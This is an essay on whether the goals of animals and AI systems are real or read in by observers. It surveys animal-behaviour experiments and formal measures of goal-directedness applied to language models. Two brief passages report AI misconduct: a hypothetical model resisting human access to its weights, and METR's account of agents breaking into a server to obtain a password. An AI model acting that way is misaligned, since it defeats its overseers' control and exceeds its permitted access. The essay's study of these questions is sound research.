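A biologist watching an animal may not be sure that it is trying to do anything, and several aims may fit what it does. Freshwater plankton, for example, move up and down in the water every day. Experiments with artificial lights show that this movement keeps the brightness around them fairly constant, so the philosopher Larry Wright took constant brightness to be its goal. He thought its function was different: to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, thinks the real advantage is more likely to be something like escape from predators. Constant brightness, constant oxygen and safety from predators would each give a different test of whether the movement succeeds.

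Some critics conclude that observers project goals onto animals, and that these goals are not facts about the animals themselves. If the critics are right, a goal-based definition of intelligence measures how well an animal does what the observer has in mind, rather than something that belongs to the animal alone.

### What biologists mean by an animal's goal

Okasha distinguishes three settings in which biologists speak of goals. He asks whether the talk in each setting is factual, reflects a human habit of seeing purposes everywhere, or is a useful way of thinking even if not literally true.

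In the broadest sense, a goal is any end that a living process reliably reaches. In the mid-twentieth century, biologists and philosophers applied the term "goal-directed" to a salmon's return to its home stream, the control of body temperature and the growth of a tadpole into a frog. The philosopher Ernest Nagel hoped to recognise such processes by their behaviour. They reach the same end from different starting points and by different routes, and they correct for disturbances. William James had earlier described much the same pattern in Romeo, who finds another way to reach Juliet when a wall blocks him.

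Okasha thinks no definition of this kind has succeeded. A marble released anywhere in a bowl also ends up at the bottom, and a definition that excludes the marble is hard to write without excluding things that should count. The behaviour often fits more than one end, as with the plankton. A salmon may also swim towards a stream that has dried up, so its goal can't be just the place where it arrives. Okasha concludes that goal-directedness is an objective feature of these processes only if they share something internal, most plausibly a state that represents the end and helps to bring it about. Otherwise the salmon and the tadpole may have little in common except that both remind people of someone with a purpose.

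Researchers who study animal minds use "goal" more narrowly, for something the animal itself represents and wants. When a predator approaches its young, a piping plover pretends to have a broken wing and leads the predator away, adjusting its display to where the predator is and how it moves. The ethologist Carolyn Ristau argues that the bird wants to lead the predator away. Okasha accepts that some animals probably have goals in this sense, because humans have them and share ancestry and much of their nervous system with other animals.

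He also gives a case where such a description would be wrong. *Portia* spiders take long detours around obstacles to reach their prey, even when this means losing sight of it, and they seem to study the ground before setting out. James took this kind of detour as the sign of a mind. But experiments indicate that the spider has no plan and follows a rule of thumb, using the horizontal lines in its field of view to determine which way to move at each moment.

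Evolutionary biologists also attribute goals to animals in another sense. They may say that a female rat kills her malformed young because she doesn't want to waste resources on them. This is a claim about why the behaviour evolved, and it can be true even if the rat has no such thought. Okasha regards it as a justified metaphor, because most of an organism's traits have evolved to serve one end, its reproductive success. The metaphor fails when an organism's traits don't serve that end. An ant that carries a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may swallow it. The climb helps the parasite complete its life cycle, so a biologist who asked what the ant was trying to achieve would misunderstand the behaviour.

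Whether an observer has projected a goal onto an animal depends partly on what the observer meant by attributing it. Legg and Hutter's formula avoids this issue because it scores an agent whether or not the agent represents anything, but it can't be used to determine which reward is right for judging a particular animal.

### Reaching an end without representing it

The Oxford ethologist David McFarland distinguished three kinds of system that observers easily confuse, according to *Guilty Robots* (2009), a review of his book *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs*. One of these, a goal-achieving system, changes its behaviour when it reaches a certain state, for instance by stopping. Woodlice, for example, move quickly in dry air and slow down in damp air, so they collect in damp places although nothing guides them there.

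A goal-seeking system works towards an end that it does not represent. A maggot crawling away from a lamp swings its head from side to side and turns towards the darker side. This takes it directly away from the light, but the maggot doesn't need an internal representation of a dark place to do it. An experimenter can steer it off course by switching on an overhead light whenever its head swings one way.

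In a goal-directed system, a representation of the goal guides the behaviour. For example, a rat might run to the left arm of a maze because it remembers food there and wants it. To an observer, the woodlouse, the maggot and the rat all look as if they are trying to get somewhere.

Writing on OUPblog, his publisher's site, McFarland admits that it is tempting to credit his dog Border with some cognitive ability when the dog seeks his cooperation. He could ask a robot's designer what happens inside the robot, and a child can talk, but a dog has no designer to ask and cannot talk. McFarland held the extreme view that even human behaviour is not really goal-directed, and that natural selection has programmed people to believe that it is. Okasha suggests that he held this view because he disbelieved in mental representation generally and could not reconcile it with neuroscience. In *Goals, No-Goals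 and Own Goals* (1989), a debate between three scientists and three philosophers, Alan Montefiore took the opposite side and argued that nobody can explain the meaningful use of language without the concepts of goal and intention.

McFarland also made a more specific argument based on how animals trade off their needs. An animal is usually short of several things at once, and meeting one need means neglecting another. If a bird represented a full stomach as its goal and ate until it was full, it would keep eating while its thirst grew dangerous or a hawk came near. Natural selection should favour animals that keep changing what they do as the benefits and drawbacks of each activity change. McFarland argued that they can do this without representing any goal.

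Suppose a bird needs 6 units of food and 4 of water, and can take in 1 unit of food or 2 units of water a minute. Each activity's score is the shortage multiplied by the rate at which the bird can reduce it, and the bird does whichever scores higher. Drinking scores 4 × 2 = 8 and eating scores 6 × 1 = 6, so the bird drinks. A minute later it needs only 2 units of water. Drinking now scores 4 and eating still scores 6, so the bird eats. If the danger from each shortage grows with its square, this rule reduces the total danger as fast as possible at every moment. To follow the rule, the bird needs only signals of hunger and thirst that strengthen as its body's stores run down, though an observer might say it was weighing two goals.

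The argument shows that a sensible trade-off doesn't prove an animal represents a goal, but it doesn't show that animals have no such goals. Someone eating a sandwich because she wants it can still put it down when the fire alarm rings, since having a goal doesn't commit her to pursuing it in all circumstances. To find out whether a rat is more like her or the imaginary bird, an experimenter needs a case in which representing the outcome would change what the rat does.

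### Rivals in love, made of cardboard

People see goals even where they know there are none. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel made a stop-motion film of about two and a half minutes in which a large cardboard triangle, a smaller one and a cardboard disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They showed the film twice to each of three groups of women students, 114 in all.

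Only the 34 women in the first group had completely neutral instructions, which were to write down what happened in the picture. One of them described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, though by the end she was calling the large triangle "he". The other 33 saw the shapes as living things, usually people but in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story. In one typical account, two men fight over a woman, who runs inside to get away and later escapes with the man she prefers.

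Heider and Simmel told the 36 women in the second group to treat the shapes as people, so their answers show how much the viewers agreed, but not how readily viewers see shapes as people unprompted. All but one described the large triangle as aggressive, bad-tempered or something similar, and half said the triangles were two men fighting over a woman. The remaining 44 women watched the film backwards and answered questions about what kind of person each shape was. All but two again saw human actions, but their stories varied much more. The viewers' interpretations therefore depended on how the shapes moved, as well as on a general tendency to tell stories.

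The experiment is good evidence that people attribute goals on slight cues, but it can't show that all such attributions are false. People watching a film of two real men fighting over a woman might tell the same story and be right. If people see goals both where they exist and where they don't, the impression of a goal proves little about whether there is one.

The same readiness can mislead people about real animals. In the 1970s, American arcades let customers play noughts and crosses against a chicken, which hardly ever lost. Halina explains in *Kinds of Intelligence* that the chicken had learned to peck a switch when a light flashed. Each peck triggered a program that chose the move, and the chicken got some grain after the last move. Customers could tell that something was selecting good moves, but they mistook the chicken for the player. The chicken may well have wanted the grain,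 but it wasn't trying to get three in a row.

### Spoiling the goal

The strongest reply to the charge of projection is that experimenters can test whether an animal's behaviour depends on a goal. In the classic experiment, published in 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson first taught hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. An observer would naturally say that the rats were pressing in order to get the pellets, but each reward might simply have strengthened a connection between seeing the lever and pressing it. A rat with such a habit would press when it saw the lever, whether or not it still wanted the food.

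Next, the experimenters made the pellets unpleasant for some of the rats by injecting these rats with lithium chloride, which made them ill, after they ate. Over several pairings, these rats ate fewer and fewer pellets. Other rats got pellets and injections at separate times, so they had no reason to connect the two and kept eating. None of the rats could press the lever during this stage, so they could not learn that pressing led to illness.

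Finally, Adams and Dickinson gave the rats access to the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced pellets. They had to withhold the pellets so that the rats could draw only on what they had learned earlier. Otherwise, a rat could have discovered during the test that pressing now led to something nasty.

The rats that had come to dislike the pellets pressed the lever less than the others. A connection between lever and pressing can't explain this, because both groups had formed the same connection and illness had never followed a press. The natural explanation is that the rats combined two things they had learned on separate occasions, that pressing brings pellets and that the pellets are bad. Adams and Dickinson made the end less desirable, instead of putting obstacles in the way of a fixed end as James had.

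Dickinson later stated two criteria for goal-directed action. First, the action must depend on whether its outcome is currently a goal for the animal. Spoiling the pellets tests this. Second, the action must depend on the causal link between action and outcome, so an animal should be able to change what it does if the food starts to follow a different action. Dickinson argues that rats meet both criteria. Okasha thinks the causal requirement is too strict, since an animal might act on something like a belief and a desire without being able to learn every change in what causes what.

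In a follow-up published in 1982, Adams found that spoiling the food reduced pressing in rats that had earned 100 rewards, but not in rats that had earned 500. The heavily trained rats kept pressing for food they no longer wanted. *Coordination of Actions and Habits in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats* (2003) gives what became the standard account, that an action begins under the control of a goal and becomes a habit with overtraining. If so, two rats can press the same lever in the same way although only one is pursuing the food, and an observer who described both as pursuing it would be projecting a goal onto the other.

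Long training doesn't always turn goal-directed actions into habits, even in rats. Garr and Delamater, in *Exploring the relationship between actions, habits, and automaticity*, trained rats on a sequence of actions for either 20 or 60 days. On an overall measure, both groups were equally goal-directed. How rats earn their food may matter. On a ratio schedule, food comes after a certain number of presses, so a rat that presses faster eats more. On an interval schedule, a press earns food only after some time has passed, so extra presses gain little and the rat has less experience of the link between pressing and eating. Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, found that the rats' goal-directed control appeared to grow with training.

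Habits have been even harder to produce in people. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that volunteers who had spent three days pressing buttons for snacks kept pressing for a snack after eating their fill of it, while volunteers with only one day's training cut back. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments that had tried and failed to produce habits through longer training. Perhaps a few days in a laboratory are too few to form the kind of habit that takes years, or perhaps volunteers think about what the experimenter wants. Either way, these failures cast doubt on the claim that practice turns goal-directed action into habit. They don't weaken the evidence for goal-directed action, since the people in these experiments kept responding to the reward's value.

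A sceptic can still ask why sensitivity to an outcome should count as having a goal rather than as a more complicated mechanism. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett thinks that attributing a goal to a system is legitimate when the goal unifies a set of its actions that no single mechanical generalisation covers. The maggot fails this test because one rule about light and head movements covers everything it does to escape the lamp. A rat would probably pass if it pressed levers, pulled chains and learned mazes for the same food, and gave up all three when the food made it ill. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, ground goals in the way an organism maintains itself, which would make a goal a fact about the organism that doesn't depend on an observer's point of view. Dennett sees less need for such grounding, because for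 him the only question is whether it helps to treat the animal as having beliefs and desires, an approach he calls the intentional stance.

The pellet experiment counters the charge that animal goals are always projections, because it shows that a particular food mattered to what these rats did. It doesn't show whether a rat also aims to survive or to leave many offspring. Researchers would have to devise a different test for plovers and plankton.

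### The wasp that became a machine

Observers can also make the opposite mistake and see a mindless routine in an animal on thin evidence. The best-known example is *Sphex*, a digger wasp that stocks her burrow with paralysed crickets for her young. She leaves a cricket at the entrance, goes inside as if to inspect the burrow, comes out and drags the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in again. The engineer Dean Wooldridge wrote in 1963 that one wasp had done this forty times, and that the wasp never thinks of pulling the cricket straight in. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical, and Dennett referred to the story repeatedly over thirty years.

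In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced the anecdote about the Sphex wasp to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, then looked for later attempts to repeat the test. The results had been mixed from the start.

| Who moved the prey | Wasps | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | Several colonies of one species of *Sphex* | In some colonies the wasps kept repeating the visit, one of them forty times; in another they gave it up, some after two or three trials |
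| George and Elizabeth Peckham, 1900 | One American *Sphex* | She dragged the prey straight in after four to seven repeats |
| Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to twenty repeats before the wasp changed her behaviour |
| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | No more than three or four repeats |
| Brockmann, 1985 | 31 great golden diggers | 12 repeated the visit all fifteen times, 10 dragged the prey in sooner, 5 stopped searching for it and 4 did not finish for other reasons |

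Fabre himself described the flexible wasps but treated them as exceptions. Wooldridge's probable source, a popular biology book, reported the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph as Fabre's, but Wooldridge left out the Peckhams'. His readers in engineering and cognitive science were unlikely to know the literature on wasps, and most did not check it.

The repeated visit may also have a use. Walter Teschner observed that some wasps turn round inside the burrow, so going in gets them into position to pull. Jane Brockmann thought that repositioning the prey each time helped stop it getting stuck on the way in. On a steep slope, where caterpillars roll away on their own, Teschner watched one wasp fail six times. On the seventh attempt she gripped the caterpillar by the middle, braked it with her legs while she turned, and got it inside. The species that Gerard Baerends saw repeat the visit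 up to twenty times also looks after several nests at once. A wasp inspects each nest, and the number of caterpillars she brings later, sometimes the next day, depends on what she found there.

None of this shows that a wasp has a goal in the sense that Adams and Dickinson tested. Some simple mechanism might make her change her behaviour after several failures, and 12 of Brockmann's 31 wasps never changed it. But a single repeated action is poor evidence about an animal's whole way of life. Halina objects to the underlying assumption that every animal is either intelligent or a rigid machine, because inborn tendencies and simple learning often help to produce flexible behaviour.

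Keijzer suggests two reasons why the wasp story has lasted. First, it suits both people who want to contrast insects with human minds, as Fabre did, and people who want to argue that human minds are mechanisms too. Second, it may work on the same intuitions as Heider and Simmel's film. In a later experiment, displays that usually looked alive stopped looking alive when viewers could control them. The experimenter in the wasp story seems to have complete control, since he makes the wasp start again each time he moves the cricket. If Keijzer is right, this control is part of why the wasp looks like a machine.

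## The objection that observers read goals into machines

A thermostat turns the heating on when a room gets too cold and off when it gets warm enough. People say it is trying to keep the room at 20 degrees, but an old-fashioned one has only a strip of two metals inside, which bends as it cools and closes a switch. Unlike McFarland with his dog, observers don't have to guess what happens inside a thermostat, yet two people who agree about every part of it can still disagree about whether it has a goal.

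### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its materials and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will do what it was built to do, so we can expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time without knowing how it works. From the intentional stance, we treat it as having beliefs and desires and expect it to do what would be sensible given them. Someone playing chess against a computer has no time to trace its currents or its program, so she does better to assume that it wants to win and will notice if she leaves her queen undefended. For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if this stance predicts its behaviour reliably, and there is no further question about whether it really has them.

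Sutton used this idea to fill a gap left by McCarthy, who defined intelligence as part of the ability to achieve goals but didn't define what it means to have a goal. Sutton calls a system goal-seeking if its outcomes are more useful for understanding it than its mechanisms. In an example Matuschak records, a householder understands a thermostat best by its goal of keeping a certain temperature, while a technician repairing it needs to know the mechanism.

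Together, the two ideas make intelligence depend on the observer as well. The thermostat would have a little intelligence for the householder and none for the technician. But Sutton treats the matter as simpler in an interview reprinted in Moontower's *what is intelligence?*, where he says that a system without goals is "just a behaving system" and denies that large language models have goals. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, suggests that their goal is to predict the next token (roughly, the next word), but Sutton doesn't accept this as a goal. By his own test, however, a language model has a goal for an observer if it helps that observer to treat it as having one. This probably does help someone who has asked the model to find the mistake in a program.

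### Why behaviour alone can't fix a goal

An observer might hope to avoid the question of usefulness by working out the goal from what the system does. Computer scientists call this inverse reinforcement learning. Instead of starting with a reward function and looking for a good policy, they start with the policy and look for the reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that some reward function fits any policy whatever. The proof is short:

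If the reward is the same number c at each of n steps, whatever the system does, then every policy earns n × c, so all policies are optimal.

Suppose a thermostat gets 1 point an hour for four hours, whatever it does. It earns 4 points whether it works, is stuck on or is stuck off, so all three behaviors are consistent with this constant reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) notes that this result assumes a system may ignore some actions that are just as good as the ones it takes. An observer who expected the system to take every equally good action from time to time could rule out the constant reward.

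A constant reward is hardly a goal, but a reward function can also favour one particular policy by giving 1 point whenever the system does what that policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. If the function rewards heating in every hour, a thermostat stuck on earns 4 points over four hours, and any thermostat that behaves differently earns less. This reward only restates the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

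Different reward functions can fit the same behaviour even when they are less contrived. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) consider a system that chooses partly at random but favours better actions. They prove that an observer who knows its policy and environment can assign any long-run value to each situation, and that exactly one reward function will then produce those values and that policy. One observer could hold that a robot is best off in the kitchen and another that it is best off in the hall, and each could find a reward function that fits the robot's every move.

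Experiments can reduce the disagreement. Suppose a cleaning robot always finishes in the kitchen, where its charger and the dustbin are. It might be seeking either one, and moving the charger to the hall would help show which. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) prove that an experimenter who can freely change where each action leads needs only a small number of environments to recover the reward function, apart from its units and zero point. They regard these two gaps as harmless, like the choice between dollars and cents. No experiment can rule out a constant reward, because any behavior is consistent with it.

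The proof assumes that the system always acts optimally. A real robot that misses its charger may not be trying to reach it, or may be bad at finding it. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve this problem, because one of the simplest explanations is that the robot is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what it does. An observer therefore has to assume something about a system's competence before inferring its goal.

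### Four choices that an observer makes

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue that the goal is only one of several things an observer has to choose. They define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and adapt four conditions for it from a 2009 paper by Barandiaran and two colleagues. They say an observer must make a choice before applying each condition. They call the four choices a reference frame, a term from physics, where a passenger's speed depends on whether one measures it from the train or the platform.

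- The agent needs a boundary. Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. In a learning program, the boundary could enclose a whole neural network and its random number generator, or only the last few layers. The best policy can differ between the two.
- The agent must be the source of its actions. A bird flaps its own wings, but a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it hardly acts. To decide such cases, an observer lists the variables that might be causes, and an agent may appear with one list and vanish with another.
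- The agent must have a goal. A broken thermostat that always gives the same output could have the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. The observer needs some principle, such as simplicity or usefulness, for dismissing these as meaningless.
- The agent must adapt. A fixed policy produces different actions in different situations, but the rule itself never changes. Whether this counts as adapting depends on which changes the observer has decided to count.

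Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than that someone has to make them. A passenger's speed depends on the reference frame, but the speed relative to the platform is still an objective fact, and a physicist can convert it into a speed relative to the train. Abel and colleagues don't yet have a mathematical definition of a reference frame or a rule for converting between frames, and they describe their argument as purely philosophical. They leave open how to choose a frame but mention predictive power as one possible principle. If some frames predict better than others, the choice between them isn't arbitrary.

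### Mice, cheese and a thousand small networks

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or from a model's internals. Most of their examples concern a mouse and cheese, but they also have in mind a language model that might be trying to stop people getting administrator access to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

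Suppose the mouse always runs to the cheese. It may want that piece, any cheese, or only some ingredient in it. It may want to eat now or to claim the cheese for later. An observer can always add another detail to the description of a goal, and the mouse's behaviour so far may fit the description with or without it. Experimenters can separate some of these possibilities by changing the cheese, much as Adams and Dickinson did by spoiling the rats' pellets, but they can't test every distinction. Still, vagueness about the details of a goal doesn't show that there is no goal. A person can be plainly hungry even if there is no answer to whether she wants this sandwich or another just like it.

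Groups of agents create a more technical problem. If two mice compete for the cheese and move at the same time, the best move for each depends on what the other will do. Even if one moves first and walks away from the cheese, the other has to decide whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. A test that compares behaviour with the best way of reaching a goal therefore needs assumptions about both mice's strategies. Game theory can supply them in small cases, but the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This seriously limits the test's practical use for AI agents that work with people and with one another, but it does not bear on whether the mice have goals, since a quantity can exist and be too hard to calculate.

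Researchers look for goals inside a model with probes, small programs trained to detect a property from the model's internal numbers. Rajcic and Søgaard object that two systems with the same goal may work differently inside. A goal may also lie partly outside the system. For example, a mouse that has learned to search for something yellow may be searching for cheese, although nothing in its head stands for cheese.

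Rajcic and Søgaard support this with an experiment on up to 1,000 small networks, each of which learned one of two artificial sorting tasks. Probes trained to identify the task from a network's weights did no better than chance, and they infer that networks do not encode goals directly. Two sorting tasks are weak evidence for this, since they hardly involve pursuing a goal. The probes also had access only to the weights, not to the activations, which are the values a network produces while it runs. A neuroscientist would have a similar problem if she had to work out what a rat was doing from a list of its synapses, without recording its brain activity.

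Rajcic and Søgaard would place AI systems in realistic simulations with other agents and study how goal-directed behaviour develops, instead of measuring goals. Researchers could record how long a system persists, how it responds to norms and how it intervenes in events, without crediting it with intentions. Rajcic and Søgaard admit that a simulation may soon be out of date, because people's uses of AI keep changing. Recording persistence also seems to require some idea of the goal. The wasp that keeps dragging her cricket back to the entrance may be persisting or just stuck, depending on what she is trying to do.

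### Patterns that don't depend on who is looking

Rajcic and Søgaard think anyone who adopts Dennett's view has to give up objective measurement. Dennett himself argued in "Real Patterns" (1991) that a pattern is real if it allows something to be described more briefly than by listing every detail, whether or not anyone has noticed the pattern.

In an earlier essay, he imagined a woman whose husband phones to say he will be home within the hour and is bringing his boss to dinner. Anyone who overhears can predict that a car with two people in it will soon arrive. A Martian who could calculate the movement of every particle would eventually make the same prediction, but might not notice that the car would also have arrived if the usual road had been closed. James saw the same pattern in Romeo, and it exists whether or not an observer notices it.

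On this view, an observer can't choose whichever goal is convenient, because predictions based on it can fail. Saying that the rock wants to pass for a rock adds nothing to what we can predict from its weight and the slope of the hill. But Dennett's reply doesn't guarantee a single correct goal. He accepted that two descriptions might predict someone's behaviour about equally well, each with its own mistakes, and that no deeper fact would decide between them.

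The simpler a machine is, the more descriptions of its goal fit it. Dennett pointed out that a thermostat's control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected differently, so there is little in the device that makes its goal a temperature. Far fewer descriptions would fit if it had several ways of detecting cold and several ways of heating the house. A thermostat may therefore be a poor guide to how definite the goals of more complicated machines are.

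### Changing what an action does

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a test that depends less on what an observer finds useful. They define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

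One of their examples is a mouse on an icy strip of three squares. It starts in the middle and chooses left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, while choosing left gives only 0.30. If the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three-quarters of the time, the two chances swap. A mouse that wants the cheese, and has had time to learn about the ice, will then choose left. A mouse with only a habit of choosing right will keep choosing right. A constant reward can't explain the switch to left, because it would give the mouse no reason to change.

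The thermostat fails the test because, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would keep switching the cooler on in a cold room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most programs that learn from rewards and then stop learning, because the training process adapts but the finished policy doesn't. They conclude that simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that creates them. This may fit language models less well, because a model can learn during a conversation that a command has a new effect, even though its weights stay the same.

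Abel and colleagues can fairly reply that the answer for the thermostat changed with the boundary. But once an observer has chosen the boundary and the variables, only an experiment can show whether the system adapts, and the observer may turn out to be wrong.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number by asking how much better a supposed goal predicts behaviour than chance does. For a single decision, their measure is

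MEG(π) = max over β of E[log p_β(D | S) − log(1/k)].

- MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, and π is the system's actual policy.
- S is what the system observes, D is what it does, and k is the number of actions it could take.
- p_β(D | S) is the probability of the action for an imaginary system that has the supposed goal and pursues it with reliability β. At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β increases it takes the best action more often.
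- E is the average over what the real system observes and does. "Max over β" means using the reliability that gives the best prediction, so that a clumsy system can still count as having a goal.

For a series of decisions, one adds up the terms.

Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The supposed goal gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best prediction also puts the chance of moving towards the cheese at 80 per cent, so its average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50 in natural logarithms. Guessing at random gives log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19.

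| Mouse's behaviour | Moves towards the cheese | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 100% | 0.69 |
| Usually goes to the cheese | 80% | 0.19 |
| Moves at random | 50% | 0 |
| Always avoids the cheese | 0% | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always gets it, because they are equally unlikely to be acting by accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that the mouse that avoids the cheese could get a negative score instead.

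This measure rules out the constant reward, which always scores 0 because it predicts no better than chance. To exclude a reward for doing exactly what the system does, MacDermott and colleagues let the observer choose which variables the goal may concern and leave out the system's own actions. The goal then has to concern something else, such as where the mouse ends up. For the same reason, they think applying the measure to a language model and the text it produces would be uninformative.

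Rajcic and Søgaard object that in a grid without cheese, a mouse searching for it looks no different from one wandering at random. Both score 0, because neither can affect whether it gets cheese. The salmon heading for a dried-up stream shows the same gap. MacDermott and colleagues say that a low score means there is a lack of evidence for a goal, not that there is no goal.

They also tried the measure on a simulated agent that has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. As they enlarged the goal from one square to four, the agent's score for that goal fell, because more policies would reach it. But the score stayed high when a program searched for the goal that best predicted the agent's behaviour. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so "reach those squares" predicted its path better than its actual goal did. The designers knew the true goal, but an observer who had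 only the score would have picked one that was too narrow, which supports Rajcic and Søgaard's worry about detail.

### Tests of language models

A system may fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by dividing how far a model beats random choice by how far it would beat it if it used its abilities fully:

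Goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

For instance, the model might build a tower 17 centimetres high when random choices would produce one of 15 centimetres and full use of its abilities would produce one of 18. Its score would then be (17 − 15) ÷ (18 − 15), or about 0.67.

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, the model had to build the highest tower it could from two blocks. Each measurement of a block had a random error, but the model could repeat it as often as it liked. The researchers also had each model estimate the height of a single block, then simulated the towers it would have built with errors of that size. In other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height,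 build those towers despite random mishaps and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia, or do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

Most of the models did not use their abilities fully. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor tower without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, and the models' ranking was roughly the same in all four tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

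These models are now well out of date, and Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models because those models often invented the results of their own actions. The larger problem is that the goal came from the prompt. A model that stopped measuring early may have cared little about the tower, or its training may have given it a competing aim of keeping answers short. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this. Their score measures how fully a model serves a goal someone else gave it, not what other goals it may have.

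Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined behavioural tests with probes. They gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and had it move one square at a time to a goal square. The model did worse on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and goal, made no significant difference.

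A key had more effect. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When there was no door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards it. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. These moves would count as errors under the instructions, but an observer who saw only the moves might say that the model wanted keys.

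The probes recovered a rough map of the grid from the model's activations, usually with the goal less than two squares from its true position. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58 per cent on average would have been right on the recovered map, so the model may often have been heading for the goal by an inaccurate map. Overall, though, its moves fitted the recovered map slightly less well (82.5 per cent) than the real grid (about 87 per cent). The moves also changed only when the researchers altered the activations in all the layers at once, and not when they altered a single layer. The probes therefore found more information about the goal's position than Rajcic and Søgaard's experiment would suggest, but no clear evidence that this information guided the model or that the model had the goal of reaching that square.

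In August 2026, investigators at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, attributed a motive to a group of AI agents to explain their conduct. Such an explanation needn't credit the agents with feelings or awareness, but it does imply something about what they would have done in other circumstances. For example, saying that an agent broke into a server to get a password implies that it would have left the server alone if the password had been in its instructions. Investigators can check this if they can run the agents again under changed conditions. If they have only the record of one episode, several motives may fit, as they may for someone who has watched a robot in a single room. The agents' written reasoning may help to narrow the choice, although Rajcic and Søgaard warn that interpreting it is highly subjective.

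## Intelligence as communication

The observers discussed so far watched an animal or a machine from the outside and tried to work out its goal. People more often judge each other's intelligence by talking. The communicative account starts from such exchanges, but its two versions share little else. In the 1970s Gordon Pask, a British researcher in cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), defined intelligence as a property of conversations. The sociologist Elena Esposito thinks that "smart" machines take part in communication and that "intelligence" is the wrong word for what they do, so she doesn't define it.

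### Pask's definition

Pask came to his theory by building machines that responded to people. One of the earliest, Musicolour, turned piano music into a light show in the mid-1950s. *Questions for Conversation Theory or Conversation Theory in One Hour* (Pangaro, 2016) describes how the lights at first followed whatever range of pitch the pianist was using. If she stayed in that range for more than ten or fifteen seconds, the machine responded less and drifted towards higher or lower notes. She had to play something different to get the lights back, so she and the machine kept changing each other's behaviour.

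In his 1976 chapter *Aspects of Machine Intelligence*, Pask asked when it is right to call something artificially intelligent. He answered that an outside observer may ascribe intelligence to a conversation if and only if the dialogue shows understanding. Most of these words have a special meaning in his theory.

- The outside observer takes no part. She describes the conversation in her own terms, and the ascription is hers.
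- A participant is a coherent set of ideas and procedures, such as a point of view. Pask distinguished it from the brain or computer that it runs on, so one person can hold a conversation with herself by arguing two sides.
- A conversation changes the understanding, concepts, intentions or values of at least one participant. If nothing changes, they have only exchanged messages.
- The dialogue is what the observer can follow. It may consist of words, drawings or any other moves whose meaning the participants share.
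- Understanding a topic means being able to explain it and also to explain how it derives from other topics.

In the test of understanding, the learner explains the topic and where it comes from, then teaches it back to the teacher, a step that Pask called teachback.

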